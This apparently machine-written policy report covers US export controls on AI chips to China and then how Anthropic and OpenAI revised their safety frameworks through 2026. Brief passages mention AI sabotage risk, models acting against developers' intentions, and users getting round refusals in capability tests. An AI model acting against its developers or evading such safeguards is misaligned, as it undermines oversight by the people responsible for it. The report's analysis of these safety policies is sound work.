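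A second tier, with somewhat lighter controls, covered chips scoring from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and chips scoring 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 with a density of about 2.9, which put it 32 points below the minimum score in the first test and about 0.3 below the minimum density in the second.

Nvidia had kept the A800's processing power and cut its data rate, but for the H20 it cut the processing power instead, to less than half the A100's. The H20 exchanged data faster than the A100 and could read its own memory at about 4,000 GB/s, faster than the H100. The 2023 test did not measure memory speed, which matters most for running a finished model because the chip has to read the model's stored numbers again for every few letters of text it produces.

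### The H20 in 2025

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or data rate. The government cited the risk that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for stock it could no longer sell. Officials imposed the requirement by notifying the company and did not change the published thresholds, so someone who checked the H20 against those thresholds would have concluded that Nvidia could still export it without a licence.

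The government reversed itself within about three months. In July Nvidia said officials had promised to grant the licences, and in August President Trump confirmed that the company would give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. Officials published no finding that the risk they had cited in April had gone away. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October.

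### Approving the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that the government would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The H200's performance score is 6.7 times the H20's.

In mid-January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have less than 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth. AMD's chip scores about 20,900 and has 6,000 GB/s of bandwidth. The bureau seems to have set the limits to fit two products the President had already approved.

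The 4,800 threshold is unchanged, and chips above it still need a licence. But the January rule exempts a class of these chips from the presumption of denial, which raises the score at which that presumption begins more than fourfold. The government once raised its practical limit on computers in a similar way, by widening an exception. Each sale of the exempted chips still needs a licence, which acts as a waiver.

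The applicant has to meet several conditions. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the maker has sold in the United States, the buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. Exports from other countries still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The H200, which is made in Taiwan, therefore has to pass through the United States on its way to China, and the US government charges a 25 per cent tariff when it enters the country. The tariff has a legal advantage over the H20 deal, which critics said was a tax on exports that the Constitution forbids, because the Constitution allows tariffs on imports.

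Case-by-case review is a standard, so its outcome depends heavily on who applies it and how carefully. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, pressed staff to approve sales faster.

### What reached China

Outsiders did not know how many chips the bureau had approved until November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records that the bureau must normally keep confidential by law. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips, and the bureau had approved about a quarter of them, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

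| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Requested, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| Approved in the same period | 879,868 |
| Of which for Tencent | 150,000 |
| Of which for Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Of which for Baidu | 43,000 |
| Of which for the carmaker BYD | 4,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Obtained by each of several large internet companies | About 10,000 |

The company figures come from Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. However, some approved buyers were added to the list only after their licences were granted, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

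The approvals are also a poor measure of deliveries. EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips*, reports that the released entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped". In July, Kessler told Congress that only a very small quantity of chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August, Beijing let in the first deliveries but required buyers to keep most of their US allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

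On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts Nvidia's sales of these chips at $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. It also gives the estimates for Hong Kong and the internet companies.

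These figures are hard to reconcile. At about $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales, or the estimate is too high. Either way, the number in use on the mainland is probably a small fraction of the number approved. As of early December 2026, American rules allow the sales, but Beijing restricts them and Nvidia is making no such sales.

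### Renting instead of buying

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent time on one in another country. The export rules governed where the hardware went, so a data centre in Malaysia could buy chips and serve Chinese customers over the internet. McQue (2026) calls this a loophole in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. The Bureau of Industry and Security made much the same argument in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) and promised to control remote access more like physical shipments.

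The new rule took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined score of 12,000,000, counted across data centres that operate as one. That is about 758 H200s, or 2,404 A100s. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

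A limit on each chip cannot stop a buyer from making up for weaker chips by using more of them, and the bureau addressed this by adding up the chips. But the two rules of 2026 are an odd combination, because the bureau had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent in China and now requires a licence before a foreign data centre can serve Tencent with 800.

### One rule withdrawn, another suspended

The bureau also dropped a much broader plan, the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule set up worldwide licensing of AI chips and controls on some models' weights (the stored numbers that make up a trained model). Close allies would have had easy access, countries such as China almost none, and most others quotas.

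In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It objected to the burden on American companies and the damage to diplomatic relations. The second objection had some force, since the quotas applied even to NATO allies such as Poland. But the text stayed in the regulations for eighteen months, until the bureau formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, and Morrison Foerster describes a lack of clarity about which parts were still valid.

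In May 2025, the bureau had promised a replacement. The November 2026 rule is a partial one. It restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The bureau cited the risk that chips would be diverted from those countries, but it exempted sales there to qualifying American-owned companies.

The United States keeps lists of foreign companies that cannot receive certain exports without a licence, but a listed company could get round this by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 the bureau issued the affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. China objected, and in November the bureau suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce in which Beijing suspended new limits on rare earth exports.

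The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it to 10 January 2027 without giving a reason. For now, subsidiaries can buy as they did before September 2025, as if the bureau had repealed the rule. But the suspension expires unless the bureau publishes a new notice each time, whereas the bureau could leave the Diffusion Rule unenforced without further action.

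### The case for selling and the case against

Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese developers who use American chips will stay dependent on them, because they write their software for Nvidia's tools and moving it to another company's chips takes work. If Nvidia cannot sell in China, Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei get its customers and the money to improve their own products. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes a milder version of the argument from Kessler, that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Trump spoke of jobs, manufacturing and benefits to taxpayers.

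Beijing's response complicates this argument. Chinese officials restricted imports to reduce their dependence on American technology, which suggests that they found the argument convincing. David Sacks, then advising Trump on AI, said in December 2025, days after Trump's announcement, that China was rejecting the H200. Roy (2026) recalled the remark in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* when the January rule came out. The revenue has also been modest. A 25 per cent tariff on $2.4 billion of chips comes to about $600 million.

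Opponents worry that a rival could use the computing power for military purposes or to train better models. If all 879,868 approved chips were H200s, they would provide as much processing power as 5.9 million H20s. Supporters answer that Nvidia already sells better chips elsewhere. Its B200 scores about 36,000, well above the new limit. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said in November that "our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced*, 2026). Strictly speaking, that is compatible with selling the H200. But a company with enough chips that are a generation old can still train a strong model, and the number of approved chips was large.

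Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 until autumn 2023. It had the same processing score as the H200, though less memory and slower links. In processing power per chip, Trump's decision therefore returned China roughly to where it had been before the government tightened the rules in 2023. Supporters can call that a modest step, but opponents can reply that the government had ended H800 sales deliberately, and that by the time of Trump's decision DeepSeek had shown what Chinese engineers could do with such chips.

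### Did the controls drift because nobody had defined their purpose?

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that the limits eroded. In their account, officials worried about AI as a weapon but never defined "weaponization", so they regulated computing power, which was easy to count. Without an agreed harm to judge changes by, the debate moved from threats to industrial advantage, and "security" became a label for whatever threshold was convenient. Gupta and Reddie call this "objective drift". Their main evidence is the government's stated reasons for dropping the Diffusion Rule and the approval of H200 exports.

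In its 2023 notice, the bureau justified the controls by explaining that AI models trained on the chips could improve weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance. But the notice does not specify how much computing power would be too much for China to have, or what a Chinese model would have to be able to do before the controls had failed. An official could therefore raise the limit without having to show that any of the three dangers had receded.

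The wording has also shifted, though mostly in emphasis. Competitiveness was a consideration from the start and became the main one in 2026. In its 2023 notice, the bureau mentioned technological leadership and said it had tried not to interfere unduly with trade. In January 2026, it justified the H200 rule by "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence".

The H20 case is better evidence for Gupta and Reddie's argument than their own examples are. The same administration restricted the chip and then agreed to release it within about three months, so a change of president cannot explain the reversal. It published no new assessment of the danger. A clear test might have forced officials to explain what had changed.

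The same vague purpose was also used to justify tighter limits. The bureau relied on it in 2023 to close the gap that had allowed A800 sales, and the government tightened the rules on remote access in November 2026. A missing definition makes a limit easier to change, but does not determine whether it is tightened or loosened. Other causes are enough to explain why the H200 limit loosened when it did, including a president who likes trade deals, a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive.

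A definition alone probably would not have held. Congress required presidents to report on the military uses of faster computers before raising the earlier limit, but they sent reports that omitted those uses and raised the limit anyway. To hold, a definition would need someone with the power to reject changes that didn't meet it.

Gupta and Reddie also argue that computing power is a poor measure of danger. One of their examples is that Chinese companies trained leading models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the export rules. This example is weaker than it looks, because R1 was built on V3, which was trained on H800s that complied only because of the gap in the 2022 rule. Their stronger example is Ukraine's army, which uses small AI models on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. No workable export limit could cover such ordinary chips.

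They propose defining weaponization by intent and capability, and testing AI systems directly for dangerous abilities. This would suit rules about models better than rules about chips. When an official decides whether to license a shipment of H200s, the models the buyer will train on them do not exist yet, so the official cannot test them.

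## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Gupta and Reddie want governments to test AI systems directly for dangerous abilities. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from an AI company, and promised in it to test its own models this way. It also promised to stop training or releasing models if the tests showed a need for safeguards it did not yet have. It withdrew this second promise in February 2026 but still delayed training its next model that November.

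### AI Safety Levels

The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have certain safeguards in place. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was for the chatbots of 2023, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic (2026) explains in its post announcing version 3.0 that it left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet tell what such capable models would need.

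Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as "a public commitment" not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. But a pause was a last resort. Under version 2.2, the company could use interim measures if it could not implement ASL-3 safeguards immediately, as long as it promptly reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

Anthropic appears never to have paused under this promise, but the promise did affect what it built. To meet ASL-3, it developed classifiers, separate AI models that screen questions and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic says the policy made such safeguards a condition of launch, which is consistent with what the company did.

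### Four changes before the rewrite

Anthropic published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Four of the promises had already loosened by the middle of 2025.

| Promise | Before | After | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| To keep its safeguards whatever rivals do | Exception only in an "extreme emergency" | Exception if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | October 2024 |
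| To test models regularly | Every three months | Every six months | October 2024 |
| To protect weights from insiders under ASL-3 | All but "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | All but sophisticated insiders and state-compromised ones | May 2025 |
| To define the next safety level in advance | ASL-4 defined by the time a model reaches ASL-3 | No such promise | October 2024 |

The two versions of the escape clause in the first row are very different. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, quotes both. The original example was a "clearly bad actor" whose recklessness was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, in a situation where AI would help to stop it. The 2024 clause required only a competitor with weaker safeguards, which is common in a competitive industry. Anthropic did promise that if it lowered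 its safeguards on this ground, it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the risk. But the clause had no equivalent of the three-month wait in the 1936 naval treaty.

Anthropic doubled the testing interval from three months to six after finishing one round of tests three days late. In its log of policy versions, Anthropic (2026) explains that the extra days had allowed better tests and that a longer interval would avoid rushed ones. This is a reasonable argument for some leeway, but a three-day delay is a weak reason to add three months. The longer interval matters more the faster models improve. An example in version 3.4 of the policy assumes yearly progress equal to a ninefold increase in computing power. At that rate, models advance by a factor of about 1.7 in three months and 3 in six. If progress doubles in Anthropic's sense, to 81-fold a year, the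 six-month factor is 9.

In the log, Anthropic also admits to other shortfalls, including tests that left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. Outsiders would probably never have learned of them, or of the three days, if Anthropic had not reviewed its own compliance and published the result.

Anthropic added the exception for insiders on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and would have had to meet the old standard. It logged the change as "a minor revision" to a footnote. A skilled employee with legitimate access is much harder to stop than an outside hacker, so the company may have been unable to meet the old standard. In that case, the old text would have required it to find interim measures or hold the model back.

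The promise to define levels in advance attracted less notice. The 2023 text contained a "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", including tests that would give early warning. The October 2024 version treated ASLs as sets of safeguards instead of classes of model, and the promise disappeared. Anthropic's version page did not mention this, although a marked-up copy linked from the page did. When a journalist asked about it in May 2025, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". The company later added that it had defined the capabilities that would call for ASL-4. That was true, but it had not published the warning tests. (Researchers have since counted unannounced changes of this kind across the industry.)

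This fourth change made the policy less of a rule in Kaplow's sense, because it let Anthropic define the next limit after building the model it would apply to.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei a deadline over military use. Williams and Freund compare it with the previous version.

| What Anthropic did | Terms |
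|---|---|
| Dropped | The promise to pause; ASL-4 and higher levels; nuclear and radiological risks as a category |
| Turned into recommendations for the whole industry | Security that could stop theft by hostile states; a "strong argument" that a model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Kept | ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons; an officer responsible for compliance; an anonymous channel for staff |
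| Added | Risk Reports every three to six months; a Frontier Safety Roadmap; an effort to match a rival's better safeguards if the cost is similar |

Risk Reports explain how dangerous the company thinks its models are, including some it uses only internally, and why it decided to go ahead. If part of the reason is that rivals are taking similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, must approve the report. The Roadmap lists public goals, which the policy describes as "not hard commitments".

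Dropping the promise to pause was an open exit, and the change to the strictest security requirement was a relocation. No existing safeguard became weaker that day, but Williams and Freund note a less obvious change. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict requirements and could relax them if its rivals were lax. Now it starts with looser ones and will tighten them if its rivals do too or if it has a clear lead. The stricter promises now work rather like the Geneva Protocol on gas, which bound governments only towards others that had joined.

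Three revisions followed within about three months. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit, as any company can. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Under 3.0, it covered models that could "significantly help" a capable team make weapons far more damaging than Covid-19. Under 3.3, a model must be able to replace a type of expert of whom there are perhaps hundreds in the world, but the damage need only be comparable to Covid-19. A model could meet either version without meeting the other, and it is hard to say which is stricter overall. Anthropic said it made the change because the new version better matches the threat it is worried about.

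### Anthropic's reasons

The company's main argument is that the danger to the public depends on every developer, so if Anthropic stopped and others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. The company also argues that it would lose its influence over the industry and its ability to do research on the most advanced models.

This argument holds if Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes other companies' models safer by more than its own models add to the danger. Nobody can check this well. If its presence mostly speeds up the race, stopping would help even if nobody followed. Williams and Freund add that an actual pause would have been a credible warning and might have prompted governments to act. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It changed the rule because it expected to be unable to keep it, before any rival had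 forced it to.

The second argument is that the tests were ambiguous. By 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still unclear. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. When the evidence was ambiguous, the company had applied the stricter safeguards anyway. Ambiguity therefore had not made the rule unworkable inside Anthropic, but it did make governments and other companies harder to persuade that a threshold had been crossed.

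Williams and Freund's third reason is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause. The problem is real, but Anthropic could instead have let an outsider decide when a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic argues that well-established organisations for external review do not yet exist.

Anthropic also cited politics, saying it had hoped that governments would help by the time models became this capable, but the US government had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards may be beyond any single company. According to the research organisation RAND, security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

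### The argument with the critics

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the same day, he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. The policy had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepted that people could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

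Critics on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, thought the word "impression" was too weak. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it accountable. Others argued that people had made career decisions based on the promise, expecting Anthropic to adjust its safeguards but not to remove the consequence of lacking them. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

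Both sides are partly right about the text. Even the first version had an escape clause, so the promise was never unconditional. But Anthropic put the 2024 clause in a footnote and the promise in its description of the whole policy, so readers who took the promise at face value were not careless. If employees repeated the promise in the same terms, the company gained trust from a stronger promise than the one it had written.

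Karnofsky also argued that he had always meant voluntary policies to lead to regulation, and that political support for slowing AI had fallen well short of his hopes. A critic answered that Anthropic should then have been loudly telling everyone that competition was forcing it to give up safety measures. Williams and Freund agree that, by its own logic, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for stronger rules.

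They were negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and pause when necessary, keep it and rely on the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third option because the second would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little to the existing risk, even when the models added a lot. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Their main worries were that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding transparency, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework".

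The Risk Reports have since been more useful than some critics expected. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August 2026 edition, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of the reports. He found much of the information new and some of it alarming. In that edition, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

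It also revealed a failure in one of the safeguards that version 3.0 had kept. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. To its credit, Anthropic published this failure itself. But readers of the policy could not have known about the gap during those months, and the promise to pause was still in force for most of them.

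### From an entry-level researcher to a doubling of progress

Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated AI research more than any other threshold. It matters because AI that speeds up AI research could make all the other dangers arrive sooner.

| Version | Threshold | Main requirement for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2 (2025), lower level | A model can fully do the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | An "affirmative case" explaining how it has dealt with the risks |
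| 2.1 and 2.2, upper level | A model can dramatically speed up progress | Also at least ASL-4 security |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | A list of plans |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or the company will "observe or expect" a doubling of progress due largely to AI | A similar list of plans |

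On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but that this was getting harder to establish and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower level. The change was defensible because a vague test is a bad trigger, and Anthropic had already written a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for the model to reach that level. But removing the limit just after Anthropic had difficulty showing that its model was under it will look like an attempt to avoid the consequences.

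Version 3.1 settled what "two years of progress in one" meant. Some readers had taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the progress itself and that this did not significantly change the policy. The difference between the two readings is large. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the example of normal progress is a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms each year:

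- normal progress: 3 × 3 = 9
- doubled progress: 9 × 9 = 81
- improvement in algorithms needed if computing power still grows threefold: 81 / 3 = 27, or three years' worth (3 × 3 × 3) in one

Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so making them work three times as fast does not triple the rate of discovery. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In that model, progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra estimates that doubling progress requires making researchers four to nine times as productive at first, and perhaps ten times by now, because the easy discoveries run out sooner. These numbers are very uncertain, but Anthropic would have reached a threshold of doubled productivity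 much earlier than one of doubled progress. The 3.0 wording fits Anthropic's interpretation better, so the change was probably a clarification, but it ruled out the stricter reading.

The words "observe or expect" make the threshold stricter, because Anthropic can no longer wait until the acceleration shows up in finished models. Other parts of the definition make the threshold harder to meet. The pace must be double both the rate the company would have expected without much help from AI and the fastest rate it saw in such conditions, over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase.

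### METR's review

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's first Risk Report in May and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic planned changes in response. METR then looked at the August report with access to a private version.

The public version of the August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic added that it was "less confident" than before that the acceleration was under the threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version called it "plausible" that the acceleration exceeded two, although Anthropic thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested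 that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Anthropic's wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two. But the measurement was far too imprecise to distinguish the two numbers, and a reader of the public version could easily have assumed the figure was well below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. It also found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then, though most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

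On the same day, METR published a broader assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, summarised in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). A small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed around 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models.

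Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers speed up too, which is a legitimate safety concern and also a commercial one. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted material, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

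### Crossing the threshold in a stock market filing

Anthropic announced its decision in the filing for its planned sale of shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions of that filing.

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
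| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

The day before the last filing, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, because that one concerns a single model and the filing concerns the expected pace of progress. But Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic also didn't specify in the filing which future models it has in mind, or how much acceleration it expects. It declared the line crossed despite a strong incentive not to, which counts in favour of the new policy, but it did so once the declaration could no longer force it to pause.

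At this threshold, the policy calls for the company to:

- carry out ambitious research projects on security, which it had already launched by April;
- keep central records of all critical AI development, and have AI search them for threats from staff and from AI systems;
- assess systematically whether its models behave as intended, partly by examining their internal workings;
- get better at finding ways round its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
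- report on all this, with a review by at least one independent expert.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed the fourth goal, for its biological weapons filters, on 6 October, almost three months early. Of the five goals, Anthropic has the least control over the outside review, and none requires the company to stop anything.

Version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to secure a model that could dramatically accelerate research against theft by hostile states, and to hold the model back if it had neither that security nor an adequate substitute. Version 3.4 keeps that level of security as a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic might not have crossed the old threshold yet, because it depended on what a model could do, while the November finding rests on what the company expects. But crossing the threshold now leads mainly to more research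 and reporting.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that the company wanted better alignment and security for the model's weights before training began, and that no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

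Nine months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic held back voluntarily, for much the same reasons the promise had covered. This is evidence against the view that a company will hold back only if it has bound itself in advance. It also slightly weakens the company's February argument, since Anthropic evidently thought it could tolerate delaying alone, at least briefly. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

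But a delay of this kind is easier to keep than the old promise. Anthropic chose the length and the standard after it knew its own position, and it will judge for itself when it is ready. A pause under the 2023 promise would have lasted until the safeguards were in place, however long that took. The company could also afford to wait. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it had raised $81 billion in a record share offering less than two weeks earlier. A binding promise matters most when a company is short of money or falling behind and would rather not stop, and the November delay doesn't show what Anthropic would do in that situation.

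Amodei did not propose to restore the promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The company's October roadmap includes a plan for a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027 (reported in EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

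In his essay, he also asks for a law that would block companies from training or releasing models above certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This is close to what Anthropic promised in 2023, except that the law would bind Anthropic's competitors too, and Anthropic could not revise it. It would answer the collective-action objection, at least among American companies, but as of early December 2026 it is only a proposal.

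## Safety thresholds at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's main competitors also promised to match their safeguards to what their models can do, and have since revised those promises. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The new version had its first serious test in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached the framework's highest level for hacking ability. Google DeepMind and xAI changed less, but each made an important passage vaguer in 2025.

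### OpenAI's two versions

In the first version, OpenAI (2023) rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. Each area got one rating without safeguards and one with them. OpenAI could release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or below. For example, a model that could help someone with basic biology training make a weapon was "high" without safeguards, but OpenAI could still release it if refusals, filters or restricted access brought the rating down to medium.

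OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two levels, High and Critical, and they describe what a model can do without safeguards.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for release | Risk "medium" or below after safeguards | For High models, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Condition for further development | Risk "high" or below after safeguards | For Critical models, the same test, and a halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard |
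| Persuasion | Tracked | Not tracked |
| Critical hacking ability, first definition | Working attacks on unknown flaws "across all software projects" | The same "in many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Enabling anyone, even without training, to make a known biological weapon | Critical | High |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it, "when available and feasible" |
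| A rival skips comparable safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may lower its own, on conditions |

OpenAI made its hacking threshold stricter, since a model no longer has to defeat all software to count as Critical, but it loosened its biological threshold and its promise of outside audits. The audits do not appear in any of the twelve entries in its change log.

OpenAI explained that it had dropped "low" and "medium" because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. This is odd, because "medium" had been the limit for release. OpenAI makes a better argument a few entries later in the log, where it calls its method for producing the second rating flawed. It had repeated its capability tests on the safeguarded model, and a model that refuses every question gets a low score even if a determined user could quickly get round the refusals. Under the new version, OpenAI has to identify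 the ways a model could cause severe harm and test its safeguards against each of them.

That method is better, but its limit is vaguer, because "sufficiently minimize" leaves open how much risk may remain, whereas "Medium" had a written definition. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds the new version clearer, and much better on the danger of a model acting against its developers' intentions inside the company. But it also says the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI rarely specifies how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

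### Persuasion

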